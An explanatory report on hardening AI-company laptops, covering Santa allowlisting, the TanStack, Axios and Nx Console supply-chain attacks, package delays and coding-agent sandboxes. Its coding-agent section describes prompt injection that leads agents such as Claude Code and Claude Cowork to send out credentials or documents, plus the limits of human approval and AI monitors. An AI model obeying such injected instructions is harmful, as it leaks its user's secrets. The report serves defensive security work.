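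Administrators can also test a single rule before enforcing it. North Pole Security's *Announcing Workshop 2026.5* describes a setting in Workshop, the company's paid management service for Santa, that allows a program to run but flags each launch, so administrators can see whom a complicated rule would affect.

### Code that nobody has seen before

When a researcher changes one line of a program and recompiles it, the resulting file has a new hash. No outside developer has signed it and no installer delivered it, so allowlisting can't use any of these checks to distinguish it from new malware. An accountant may never run such a file, but a researcher may run dozens in a day, and requiring someone to approve each one would make the researcher's job nearly impossible.

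Signing the files with a development certificate may not solve this. The release notes in North Pole Security's *northpolesec/santa 2025.9* indicate that Santa can ignore a rule that would otherwise match a program signed with such a certificate.

Santa handles newly built programs mainly through compiler rules. An administrator marks a program in the build process, usually the last one to write the finished file, as a trusted compiler. When that compiler closes or renames a file, Santa checks whether the file is a Mac program and, if so, creates a rule that allows it on that Mac for six months. The researcher can run the new tool immediately, but a colleague who receives a copy can't, because the rule doesn't apply on the colleague's Mac. Administrators have to turn this feature on separately, or Santa will treat a compiler rule as an ordinary allow rule and block the new tool.

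A company should have as few compiler rules as possible, because each one lets a program create approvals. If an administrator marked a general copying tool as a compiler, malware could gain approval by having the tool copy it.

Even a well-chosen compiler rule can help an attacker, because it approves files written by a trusted compiler without checking what they do or where their source code came from. Someone who can already run commands on the laptop, perhaps through a script in an approved program, can use the compiler to turn malicious source code into an approved program. The rule still blocks malware that arrives already compiled.

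Some companies may prefer to loosen the restriction for a limited time. North Pole Security's *northpolesec/santa 2025.12* announced On-Demand Monitor Mode for Workshop customers, aimed at developers who constantly build new programs. A developer switches the Mac to monitor mode for a set period, and it returns to lockdown automatically. The company's *Announcing Santa 2026.1* describes a later version with a menu that shows the time remaining and lets the user renew it before it runs out. A researcher who keeps renewing it can effectively keep the Mac out of lockdown all day. Monitor mode is much more permissive than a compiler rule because any unknown program can start during that period, regardless of what created it.

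The other approach is to avoid running new code on the laptop. The researcher edits code there but compiles and runs it on a separate development machine, such as a server in a data centre. The laptop can then stay in strict lockdown. If the new code turns out to be malicious, it runs on a machine without the researcher's browser cookies, email or saved passwords.

The development machine needs its own protection, but allowlisting may not suit it. On Linux, fapolicyd would block a newly compiled program, as Santa would. An administrator could approve a whole folder for such programs, but any malware that can write to the folder could then run. Researchers often package experiments in containers, which bundle a program with the files it needs. STIG Viewer's *Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026) cautions that fapolicyd can cause problems when containers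 start, and that a bad configuration can make the whole system unusable.

A company might therefore let the development machine run any code but limit what that code can reach. The machine could have no access to model weights by default, hold only short-lived credentials, and block outbound traffic, as Anthropic now does on its computing clusters. This seems best for researchers who work with weights, although it is less convenient than running everything on a laptop. It works only if they don't copy long-lived credentials to the development machine to save time.

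### Official advice and the lack of measurements in it

The NIST guide and the Australian guidance agree on most of the practical steps. Both want companies to identify approved software, write rules for it and keep the rules current, and both accept path rules only where attackers can't change the files. The Australian centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, adds several specific recommendations:

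- Check the rules, and whether they work as intended, at least once a year.
- Log both allowed and blocked programs, with the file name, time and user.
- Combine the publisher's name with the product's name in rules based on a certificate.
- Use Microsoft's lists of Windows programs and drivers to block, because attackers can misuse some software that most allowlists approve by default.

Sedgewick and colleagues are more cautious about who should use allowlisting. They strongly recommend it for high-risk computers where security matters more than unrestricted use. For ordinary company computers, they recommend first weighing the benefit against the disruption, and they warn that allowlisting needs dedicated staff. They also consider it more practical on computers that run the same programs every day.

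This advice doesn't fit AI researchers well. Their laptops are high-risk because of what they can reach, but researchers don't run the same programs every day. The guide therefore supports strict rules on those laptops, but it also implies that the rules will be unusually hard to maintain. Moving experiments to separate machines solves much of this problem because it leaves a fairly stable set of programs on the laptop.

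Sedgewick and colleagues wrote that properly configured allowlisting can stop most malware from running, and can be much better than conventional antivirus software at stopping unknown malware. The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls application control one of the most effective ways to protect a system. These are official judgements, and neither publication supports them with infection rates or a controlled comparison. Figma's figures count rules and don't measure how much malware Santa stopped.

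The judgements are still credible for malware that arrives as a separate program, because a correctly configured lockdown will block a file that matches no rule. They are much less informative about how many real attacks depend on such a file. An attacker who works entirely through approved programs would bypass a perfect allowlist, and a figure for blocked files would not include that attack.

### How allowlisting differs from EDR

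Application allowlisting allows or blocks a program before it starts, based on what the file is or where it came from, whereas EDR monitors what happens afterwards. North Pole Security, which promotes Santa, argues that the security industry has spent too long chasing threats that are already inside. The company has an interest in making that argument, but it is right that blocking a program at launch leaves much less to clean up.

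The two methods also fail in different ways. Allowlisting blocks unfamiliar programs, so its typical error is to block legitimate work. EDR normally has to recognize something suspicious before it acts, so it can miss a new attack or detect it only after the data has gone. But EDR may catch the malware signed with the stolen key, which Santa might allow, if that malware starts reading saved passwords and sending them to an unknown server. EDR can also detect strange behaviour in an approved editor that an attacker has taken over.

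Santa can also restrict some of what running programs do. According to tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, Aaron Osborne's account of Figma's rollout describes rules that let only approved programs open certain files, such as those where browsers store cookies. Such a rule could have made the cookie theft at CircleCI harder even after the malware had started. It wouldn't help against malware that controls the browser, since the browser needs to read its own cookies.

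The Australian guidance tells organizations not to replace antivirus or other security software with application control. A company can also use these tools together during an incident. If EDR finds malware on one laptop, the company can search Santa's logs for the file's hash to find other Macs that tried to run it. It can then add a rule that blocks the hash, even on Macs in monitor mode. The attacker can defeat that rule by changing a single byte of the file, but Santa would still block the changed file as unknown on a Mac in lockdown, unless a broader rule allowed it.

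## Packages, scripts, browser extensions and coding agents

Every allowlist for a researcher's laptop has to include some programs that run other people's code, such as the Python interpreter, which reads instructions from a text file and carries them out. When a researcher runs a Python script, the program that starts is Python, so it matches the allowlist rule for Python whether the script trains a model or copies passwords.

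### What the approval leaves out

| Approved program | What it loads later | What that code can usually reach |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter, such as Python or Node.js | Scripts and libraries | Anything the employee's account can |
| Package manager, such as npm or pip | Packages, some of which run code while they install | Anything the employee's account can |
| Code editor | Extensions, many of which update themselves | Often anything the employee's account can |
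| Browser | Web pages and extensions | For a page, little outside the browser; for an extension, the pages and sessions its permissions cover |
| Coding agent | Requests, project files, web pages, and commands it writes itself | Anything the employee's account can, unless a sandbox limits it |

A more precise allowlisting rule doesn't help. A hash rule can confirm that a laptop has the right copy of Python, but Python's hash is the same whichever script it runs.

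Some allowlisting products can also restrict scripts, but researchers constantly write new ones, so script rules cause them the same trouble as rules for newly compiled programs. A company can remove Python and Node.js from the laptops of employees who don't program, but researchers need these tools, so it has to check packages and extensions before researchers install them or limit what they can access when they run.

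### How TanStack's release system published malware

TanStack is a family of free JavaScript libraries for building websites. Developers install them from npm, a public package registry. One TanStack package gets more than 12.7 million downloads a week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*.

On May 11, 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages without stealing anyone's npm password. TanStack's own account, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces, describes how the attacker went through the project's automated build system:

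1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, as anyone can with an open-source project. An automated job built the proposed code before any maintainer had approved it.
2. The build left tampered files in a cache, where the project keeps files that its other automated jobs reuse to save time. The attacker then emptied and closed the proposal, but the tampered files stayed in the cache.
3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started the release job. The job loaded the tampered files and ran them.
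4. The attacker's code took a short-lived token from the job's memory. npm treats this token as proof that TanStack's release job is publishing, so it accepted the malicious packages.

The malware ran automatically when someone installed an affected package. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the malware collected credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm, sent them out through an encrypted messaging network, and tried to publish infected versions of any other packages the victim maintained. It was part of a self-spreading campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, which had reached more than 170 packages, according to The Next Web.

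An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50. TanStack had no alarm of its own and acknowledged in its review that it was partly lucky, because the malware broke the project's tests and so attracted attention. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

Application allowlisting would probably not have stopped this malware on a developer's laptop. It was written in JavaScript, so Node.js could run it, and a developer who uses npm needs Node.js on the allowlist.

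### What the malware reached at OpenAI

The attack affected two employee devices at OpenAI. The company's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (May 13, 2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal source code repositories that the two employees could open. The malware took some credentials from those repositories.

The repositories also contained certificates for signing OpenAI's products on iOS, macOS and Windows. In its answers to users, the company also listed Android. OpenAI didn't say whether the attacker had copied these certificates, but it replaced them as a precaution.

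OpenAI said it had found no evidence of:

- access to customer data
- a compromise of its production systems or intellectual property
- changes to its published software, or malware signed with its certificates
- misuse of the stolen credentials, or further access by the attacker

The statement about intellectual property needs some care, because the attacker accessed source code repositories and source code is intellectual property. OpenAI says the attacker took only credentials from them. It had hired an outside forensics firm, but the notice doesn't include the firm's findings. The notice also doesn't mention model weights, so it covers them only if they count as intellectual property.

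OpenAI isolated the affected systems and accounts, ended the users' sessions, and replaced every credential in the affected repositories. It also temporarily restricted code deployments.

Replacing the Mac certificate took longer, because revoking it immediately could have stopped customers from installing or opening genuine apps. OpenAI gave Mac users until June 12 to update and meanwhile worked to block new notarizations with the old certificate. Notarization is Apple's check on apps from outside its store, and macOS by default blocks those that haven't passed. Companies whose allowlists approved OpenAI's apps by certificate would also have had to change their rules.

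### The Axios incident and the unfinished rollout

OpenAI was still installing controls that could have prevented this. It had sped up that work because of an earlier attack on Axios, another popular JavaScript library.

On March 31, attackers took over an Axios maintainer's npm account and published two versions of the package containing a backdoor for Windows, macOS and Linux. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News (2026). One of OpenAI's automated jobs for signing Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version. The job had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT's desktop app and three other products.

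OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concluded that the malware had probably not managed to take the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job's steps ran. OpenAI replaced it anyway and blamed a misconfigured job with two faults:

- It used a floating tag, a version label that someone can later move to different code. A commit hash would have identified one exact version.
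- It had no minimum release age, a setting that makes a package manager ignore versions published too recently.

OpenAI then sped up work to better protect credentials in its build systems, set minimum release ages in package managers, and install software to check where new packages came from. It rolled out the changes in phases, and they had not reached the two employees' devices when the TanStack attack came six weeks after Axios. OpenAI said the updated settings would have prevented the download.

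OpenAI then also had to replace the certificate it had issued after the Axios incident, so Mac users faced another update deadline soon after the May 8 one.

OpenAI had correctly identified a weakness and chosen a suitable remedy, but the remedy didn't protect laptops that hadn't received it. The company didn't say what share of its devices had the new settings by May 11, or how it decided who would get them first. Employees who can open repositories containing signing certificates should probably be among the first.

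### The credential that Grafana missed

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, fared worse in the same attack. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) records malicious code running on the company's build machines at 19:21 on May 11, about a minute after the first packages appeared. Automated systems can install a new version long before anyone has time to look at it. The attack did not come in through an employee's laptop, so laptop controls would have made no difference.

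Grafana replaced the credentials it thought the malware had taken, but missed one. On May 14 the attacker began using it to copy the company's repositories, eventually copied all of them, and then demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay. Its investigation found no access to customers' production systems and no lasting changes to its code, and the security firm Mandiant corroborated the findings.

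Grafana's cleanup took weeks. The company scanned 1,200 repositories, audited 280 applications connected to its GitHub account, and froze all noncritical code changes for about a week. It now requires each repository to use short-lived credentials with narrow permissions before leaving the freeze, so an overlooked credential can do less damage.

When OpenAI published its notice on May 13, Grafana also believed it had replaced every exposed credential. OpenAI may well have been right, but two days is early to be sure that a thief has no working credentials left.

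Mistral AI, a French AI company, traced its part in the attack to a developer's device. Its *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) says the worm led to malicious versions of the software development kits that Mistral's customers use, although Mistral's infrastructure was unaffected. The malicious npm versions didn't work because they referred to a missing file. An attacker who compromises a developer's device at an AI company can therefore reach the company's customers as well as its secrets.

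### Waiting before installing

A minimum release age gives other people time to discover that a package is malicious. Suppose a company sets it to seven days, and an engineer asks for the latest TanStack package at 20:00 on May 11. The package manager ignores versions published after 20:00 on May 4 and installs the newest one published by then.

The table compares a one-day and a seven-day rule, using UTC. The urgent fix in the last row is made up.

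| Release | Published | When it disappeared | One-day rule allows it from | Seven-day rule allows it from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious Axios version | March 31 | Within hours | April 1 | April 7 |
| First malicious TanStack versions | May 11, 19:20 | Later that evening | May 12, 19:20 | May 18, 19:20 |
| Malicious Mistral npm packages | May 11, 22:45 | Early on May 12 | May 12, 22:45 | May 18, 22:45 |
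| Genuine fix for a flaw under attack | June 1, 12:00 | Still available | June 2, 12:00 | June 8, 12:00 |

SecurityWeek reported that the Axios packages were available only briefly, and Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* reported the removal of the TanStack files. GitLab's *Broken dropper in @mistralai/mistralai, @mistralai/mistralai-azure, @mistralai/mistralai-gcp* (2026) gives the times for Mistral. Even the one-day rule would have required a wait longer than any of the three attacks. A longer wait protects against malware that takes more time to find, but these three attacks were discovered quickly, so they can't show how common such malware is.

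The last row shows a drawback of the seven-day rule, since the company keeps using the flawed version for a week while attackers exploit it. An exception can avoid most of that delay. If the security team reviews the fix and approves it at 16:00 on June 1, employees wait four hours instead of 168. The exception should cover only that version, because turning the rule off for everyone would also let in anything else released that day. Someone has to review the fix because an attacker could describe a malicious release as urgent.

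The right delay also depends on the machine. A flaw in a web server's library may be open to attack from the whole internet, while the same flaw on a laptop may be hard to reach. A company could reasonably set a long delay on laptops and keep a faster approval process for its public servers.

Waiting works only if somebody examines the package in the meantime. Security companies and independent researchers do this for popular packages, and in TanStack's case they were quick. Malware that stays inactive for two weeks, or that sits in an obscure package, could go undetected until the delay ends.

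### Why valid provenance didn't prove the packages safe

Provenance is a signed record of the source repository and automated job that produced a package. If a project's releases normally include this record, a provenance check can expose a release that an attacker published from their own computer after taking over a maintainer's account. This could help against an account takeover like the one at Axios.

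The malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance, which correctly identified TanStack's release job as their source. According to *CVE-2026-45321* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the attacker published them through the project's legitimate connection to npm and didn't modify the release instructions. Strobes, a security vendor, wrote that provenance checkers couldn't distinguish the packages from genuine releases.

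The record identifies the job but doesn't show that every program running inside it was trustworthy. A laptop's hardware key has the same limit, because malware on the laptop can get valid signatures without stealing the key.

A more detailed check might have worked. Both malicious batches came from jobs that ended in failure. Failed tests had caused the jobs to skip their normal publishing step, and the attacker's code published the packages itself. A check that accepted only packages from the normal publishing step would have rejected both batches. TanStack listed something similar among its possible improvements.

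Of the controls OpenAI was rolling out, the minimum release age is therefore the one that would have blocked these packages. Software that checked only for valid provenance would probably have let them through. Provenance checks are still useful against attacks that use stolen accounts, which are simpler to carry out.

### One place to get packages

An internal package mirror is a company's own copy of the packages its employees may install. Laptops download packages from the mirror, and the company blocks their access to the public registry. The security team can then require a minimum release age, check provenance, or remove a bad version in one place. The mirror's logs also show who downloaded the bad version, so the team doesn't have to search every laptop.

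A mirror might have made an unfinished rollout less dangerous. If every laptop already had to use it, one change on the mirror would have applied to all of them at once, including any that hadn't received new package manager settings. But connecting every laptop to the mirror also requires a rollout, and employees can easily bypass it if they can still reach the public registry.

If the mirror copies each new version immediately, it will distribute malware as fast as the public registry does. It may also keep a malicious version after the registry has deleted it. Packages can also fetch some of their parts from elsewhere. The malicious TanStack packages fetched one directly from GitHub, so a company would have to block such downloads or send them through the mirror too.

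### An extension that was malicious for 18 minutes

Extensions add features to a browser or code editor and run inside it. A browser extension with permission to read every website can read any internal document the employee opens there. Binding the session to the laptop doesn't prevent this, because the extension runs in the employee's own browser. Editor extensions can be more dangerous, since many can run commands on the computer.

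An extension allowlist blocks every extension the company hasn't approved. The company then no longer has to trust a large number of unknown developers, but GitHub's breach in May 2026 shows why approving an extension by name isn't enough.

The breach began with the TanStack attack, which led to the compromise of a developer who worked on Nx Console, an extension for Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026). On May 18 a malicious version appeared in Microsoft's extension store. Security Boulevard's *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026) reports that it was there for 18 minutes and that it looked and behaved like the real extension while running a program that stole credentials. Editors that updated automatically could install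 it without anyone choosing to.

One of the affected devices belonged to a GitHub employee. GitHub detected the intrusion the same day, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026), but the attacker had already reached internal repositories. In GitHub's statement, *Investigation update*, Wales reported that the company had started replacing its most important credentials that day. GitHub had found no evidence of harm to customer information stored outside those repositories.

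A software company might well have approved Nx Console, a legitimate tool. A list of approved names would then have allowed the malicious version too. The company also needs to approve specific versions, or delay updates as it does for packages. Even an hour's delay would have been long enough to avoid the malicious version of Nx Console.

Allowing fewer extensions means fewer updates to check. Sales staff don't need an extension that runs build tools, and most researchers could probably manage with a short list. Companies should be stricter with browser extensions that can read every page, because so much internal work happens in the browser.

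### Keeping packages away from the employee's credentials

All of these checks can miss a malicious package, so it also matters what the package can access when it runs. On an ordinary laptop, that may include cloud keys, GitHub tokens and browser cookies. An isolated development environment keeps most of these out of reach. It can be a separate development machine, or a container or virtual machine on the laptop with only the project's files and a short-lived credential for that project.

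If OpenAI's two employees had installed the package in such an environment, the malware might have reached only one repository instead of every repository they could open. It could still have altered that project or stolen its code. An employee also loses this protection by making the whole home folder available inside the environment, which is tempting because it saves setting up each tool again.

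Isolation also makes monitoring harder. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that runs code in a virtual machine. Customers' EDR software could detect that the virtual machine was running but not what happened inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company that moves research into virtual machines should plan to install monitoring inside them.

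### A coding agent has the employee's access

A coding agent is an AI program that reads a project, changes its files and runs commands to complete a task. On a laptop, it usually acts through approved programs under the employee's account. The allowlist permits the agent and the tools it starts, and a gateway checks that the laptop is managed and the right user is signed in. Neither check shows whether the employee wanted a particular command to run.

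An attacker can also put instructions in text the agent reads, such as a web page or a project's documentation, and the agent may treat them as part of its task. This attack, called prompt injection, can make the agent act against its user's interests without installing any malware, so allowlisting and antivirus software may have no suspicious file to detect.

The original safeguard was to ask the employee before each risky action. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) states that most internal users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, auto-approve code changes and simple commands such as running tests. Anthropic also found that human review of other commands was weak even against simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant, probably because reviewers almost never see one. Across all Claude Code users, about 93 percent of requests were approved. Most of those requests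 were presumably harmless, but people who approve requests all day are likely to stop reading them.

Anthropic also has an AI monitor, which in February covered at least 10 percent of code edits and commands for more than 90 percent of employees. It caught 91 percent of 187 synthetic attack attempts in a test. But it reviewed actions after they happened, too late to stop a stolen key from leaving the laptop.

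In a controlled internal exercise the same month, an employee tricked a colleague into passing a malicious request to Claude Code, which sent credentials out in almost every attempt. The model may have no reason to refuse a request that appears to come from the user, so Anthropic argues that companies should first limit what an agent can reach.

### File and network limits

A sandbox for a coding agent limits which files the agent can access and which network connections it can make. The operating system enforces these limits regardless of what the agent has read or what the employee has approved within the sandbox. Suppose malicious instructions tell an agent to find a cloud key and send it to an unknown server. The outcomes below follow from how the limits work.

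| Sandbox | Can the agent read the key? | Can it send the key out? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Network limits only | Yes | Only through a permitted destination |
| File limits that exclude the key | No | It has no key to send, but it can send anything else it can read |
| Both | No | It has no key to send, and other data can leave only through a permitted destination |

Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write within the project's folder, and blocks network access by default. Anthropic says the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84 percent, because the agent no longer has to ask about actions within these limits. Employees can then look more closely at the remaining requests. A company using such a design would still want to prevent the agent from reading credential files, and OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, describes a setting for that.

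OpenAI (2026) explained how it runs Codex on its employees' computers. Codex has to work inside a sandbox. A network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. An automatic reviewer may approve low-risk requests. Codex's sign-in credentials are kept in the operating system's protected store. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes between settings that employees can change and requirements they can't. The sandbox needs to be a requirement, since an employee might otherwise turn it off when it gets in the way.

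OpenAI also collects logs of what employees asked Codex to do, which commands it ran and which requests someone approved. If EDR software reports that an agent opened an unusual file, investigators can use the agent's logs to check whether the employee asked for it. The company needs to protect these logs because prompts can contain confidential research.

Even a short list of permitted destinations can be too permissive. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude Cowork upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the connection because Cowork needs Anthropic's service. Anthropic changed the sandbox to accept only requests carrying that session's own token. An AI company should make the same check for code hosting, file storage and any other service where outsiders can have accounts.

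A sandbox also has to start before any of the project's code runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let a project's code run before the employee had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code load the project's settings only after the employee agrees.

OpenAI published its account of Codex on May 8, three days before the TanStack attack. In its later notice, it didn't say whether a person or an agent had installed the malicious package on the two devices. If an employee typed the install command in an ordinary terminal, a sandbox around Codex would not have affected the installation.

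## Costs to employees and the handling of exceptions

Device controls take up employees' time even when they work as designed, because a rule strict enough to block unknown malware also blocks some legitimate work.

| Cost | How it arises | Who bears most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked tools | Allowlisting stops a program that matches no rule | People who install or build unusual software |
| Waiting for approval | Someone has to review the program before it can run | People whose tools nobody else uses |
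| Lost access | The laptop misses an update and its trust tier drops | People who put off restarts, often because a long job is running |
| Repeated sign-ins | Sessions expire, or a sensitive action needs a fresh second factor | People with privileged access |
| Less privacy | Security software records what runs on the laptop | Everyone, especially people who also use the laptop for personal matters |
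| Rule upkeep | Software changes, so the rules have to change too | IT and security staff |

Blocked tools and waits for approval most affect researchers who compile and test new software every day, because each build is an unknown program. Compiler rules and separate development machines can prevent most of these blocks, so how often researchers are blocked depends heavily on whether their company has set them up. The problem isn't solved, though. In October 2026, more than a decade into Santa's development, North Pole Security's *News from the North Pole* announced a release meant to make lockdown "livable for developers".

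Researchers may lose more than other employees from a forced restart, which can interrupt an experiment that has been running for days. Those with access to model weights also have to sign in more often. Eight extra sign-ins a day at half a minute each take only four minutes, but one of them may come in the middle of a long file transfer.

Employees also lose privacy, which is harder to measure than lost time. Markowsky and White, who had both led Santa's development at Google, show a sample Santa log entry in *Santa Past, Present, And Future*. It contains the user's name, the program's location and the arguments given to the program, which often include file names. Investigators need these details after an attack, but an administrator could also use them to see what an employee does during a lunch break. A company can limit who reads the logs and how long it keeps them. According to Ladenheim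 and King, Google's troubleshooting system sometimes hides personal information from the technician fixing the device.

### What Google learned from moving its staff

BeyondCorp could have disrupted much of employees' everyday work. Google was moving laptops to a network from which they could reach servers only through a gateway, and older applications that needed a direct connection would fail there. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google found these applications in advance. While each laptop was still on the old network, a simulator on it recorded which connections the new network would have refused. Google moved the laptop once the records suggested that its owner could keep working.

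The whole program took years, but after Google put its web applications behind the gateway, this automatic process moved more than half of the company's devices within a year. Employees with urgent deadlines could use a web page to postpone their move. Google later made the new network the default, site by site, and gave exceptions to people whose jobs depended on applications it hadn't fixed.

BeyondCorp problems initially made up 0.8 percent of the issues that Google's tech support handled, and 0.3 percent by 2017. Peck and colleagues also counted 30 percent fewer support issues than for similar internal IT changes. These are good results, but they count requests for help rather than lost time, so they leave out employees who spent an hour solving a problem alone or gave up. Peck and colleagues also roughly estimate that the time saved by not using a VPN easily outweighed the cost of the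 project, but they don't give the numbers behind the estimate.

Google also had to explain refusals. According to *BeyondCorp 5*, its gateway returned about 12 million access-denied pages a day, or more than 120 per employee, since Google had fewer than 100,000 employees at the time. Most were presumably automated requests, repeated attempts or visits by outsiders, since anyone on the internet could reach the gateway, so the figure doesn't measure how often refusals interrupted someone's work. Google still couldn't investigate that many refusals by hand, because even an experienced engineer might need several minutes to find the cause of one.

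Google gave employees a portal they could open from the refusal page. It rechecked the request against the access rules and showed in plain language what had failed. If the employee had to belong to a certain group, for example, the portal named the group and linked to the page for joining it. The same information would help an attacker, so less trusted devices got vaguer explanations. In extreme cases, the portal showed only an instruction to contact support, whose staff checked the person's identity first.

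Ladenheim and King say that the engineers who write a rule must also write the instructions for fixing a device that fails it, and that employees get a pop-up warning before a device loses access. An employee whose laptop is lost, stolen or left at home can borrow a Chromebook from a self-service station for up to five days and be working again within minutes. A company could offer the same to someone whose laptop has failed a check.

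Some problems came from ordinary situations that had little to do with security. Hotel Wi-Fi sign-in pages interfered with the browser extension that sent traffic to the gateway, and employees couldn't reach their home printers because the extension sent those requests to the gateway too. Employees had to turn the extension off temporarily, and Google added messages telling them when to do so.

### Letting employees vote on software

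Google ran most of its computers in lockdown, and Markowsky and White write that maintaining the allowlists centrally was "not feasible at scale". Google let employees do much of the work through a system called Upvote, which Suh and Saltonstall (2021), in *Peer reviewed 'allow' and 'deny' software installation decisions to enable scalable protection*, describe. Each company sets its own voting thresholds. Suppose the local threshold is three votes and the global one is 50:

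1. Santa blocks an unknown program on a researcher's Mac. The researcher opens Upvote, looks at a malware analysis from VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, and votes to allow the program.
2. Two colleagues who want the program also vote for it. All three can now run it, but nobody else can.
3. A fourth person who wants it has to vote first and can then run it too.
4. After the fiftieth vote, everyone can run it without voting.
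5. If anyone flags the program as malware along the way, voting stops until an administrator has reviewed it.

A Mac application can contain many separate programs, so Upvote lets employees approve the whole set with one vote. Macs used to receive the resulting rule at their next synchronization, up to ten minutes later, but Google cut this wait to seconds by using push notifications.

Suh and Saltonstall argue that the local threshold limits any mistake to the computers of the people who voted, and that employees will notice a program that tries to install itself silently. Both points are fair for an ordinary company, but at an AI company the three people who vote for a doctored research tool might all work on the weights team, whose computers an attacker most wants. A VirusTotal scan may also miss malware built for a single target. A company could let most staff keep voting but require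 a security review for any laptop that can access the weights.

Voting also doesn't help with a program that a researcher has just compiled, because no colleague has a copy to vote on. Google used compiler rules for these programs. It also let employees who build software ask to switch from lockdown to monitor mode if their machines passed certain checks. Suh and Saltonstall advise limiting that permission to exceptional cases.

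The evidence that voting works comes mainly from people who built it. In Google's *Note* on archiving the public version of the code, the Upvote team reports that voting works at Google. North Pole Security's *Social voting*, a page promoting the company's own version, reports more than a decade of use at Google, on over 100,000 Macs. This is good evidence that voting is workable at a large software company. Neither page gives the number of blocks, the usual wait for enough votes, or how often employees approved something harmful.

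### How much time blocked programs take

*Implementing Application Whitelisting with Google Santa and Upvote (Part 1 of 2)* describes a smaller deployment at Praetorian, a security company whose engineers download and write hacking tools, so their software is probably about as unusual as AI researchers'. In the first user study, an employee might have to approve 20 or 30 applications. As more people joined, the number fell below five, and many non-technical employees had none to approve. Part 2 attributes much of the improvement to studying what people used and approving the common programs beforehand.

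The company lost enough productivity in the first couple of days that the project needed management's approval. Praetorian's account is undated and omits how many employees took part, how long approvals took and how many support requests followed. Figma's median of three personal rules per employee suggests a similarly light burden after the initial period, but it also excludes waiting time. This is thin evidence for a control that can interrupt anyone at work, and none of it comes from an AI company. A company can better estimate its own block rate by using monitor mode for a few weeks.

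A company can estimate how much time employees lose to blocked software by measuring how often blocks occur and how long each one delays them. Suppose 2,000 employees each meet one block a fortnight and lose ten minutes to it. Together they lose about 167 hours a week, roughly the working time of four people. If the company prevented 80 percent of these blocks by automatically approving common software before anyone tried to run it, the loss would fall to about 33 hours a week, assuming the remaining blocks still took ten minutes each.

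| Arrangement | Blocks a week | Minutes lost per block | Hours lost a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic approval | 1,000 | 10 | 167 |
| Automatic approval of common software | 200 | 10 | 33 |
| The same, but the remaining cases are harder | 200 | 45 | 150 |

The last row shows why the number of blocks alone is not enough to judge the system. Automatic approval removes the easy cases, and the remaining unusual programs may take much longer to check. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each of the 200, the security team also needs 50 hours a week, which is more than one full-time job.

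A small average loss, such as five minutes per employee per week, can also hide a very uneven burden. If 100 researchers each build five new programs a day and each program causes a ten-minute block, each researcher loses more than four hours a week. A compiler rule would remove nearly all of that loss, while automatic approval of common software would not reduce it.

### What 98 percent coverage leaves open

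The obvious way to relieve these researchers is to exempt them from the rule, and a few exemptions may look harmless. Suppose a share *c* of the company's devices enforces the rule and an attack reaches *n* devices at random. The chance that a given device is protected is *c*, so the chance that all of them are protected is *c* multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of reaching at least one unprotected device is therefore:

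1 − *c*<sup>*n*</sup>

With 98 percent coverage and 50 devices, this is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64 percent.

| Coverage | 10 devices reached | 50 devices reached | 100 devices reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 98% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The attack may still fail on an unprotected device, since EDR or another control could stop it, and it could succeed on a protected one. But the table shows why finishing a rollout matters. Going from 98 to 99.9 percent coverage changes few laptops, yet it cuts from 64 to 5 percent the chance that at least one of 50 devices is unprotected. When the TanStack malware reached two of OpenAI's devices, neither had yet received the settings that would have blocked it.

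The formula assumes independence, meaning that knowing whether one device is protected gives no information about the next. In practice, attacks and exceptions both tend to cluster. A malicious email to the sales department might reach 50 laptops, none with an exception, in which case 64 percent is far too high. A doctored developer tool goes mainly to people who build software, and they are the most likely to have asked for exceptions.

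A company might have 2,000 laptops and 40 exceptions, 30 of them on a team of 150 engineers who run its research systems. Coverage would be 98 percent across the company but only 80 percent on that team. If an attack reached ten of the team's laptops at random, the chance that at least one was unprotected would be about 90 percent, whereas a calculation from the company-wide figure would give about 18 percent. These engineers also have more access than most employees, so compromising one of their laptops would do more damage. The company should therefore measure coverage separately for people who can reach weights, source code or signing keys.

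### One exception, from request to expiry

Some exceptions are unavoidable. Google might exempt Android developers who test an older version of the system from update requirements, because they can't run those tests on an updated phone. The company still has to decide what the exception covers and when it ends.

Suppose an engineer measures the speed of training code with a tool that doesn't yet work on the newest version of macOS. The company requires that version by March 1, and the tool's maker expects to release a fix in April. The record of the exception might look like this:

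| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The engineer, with their manager as backup |
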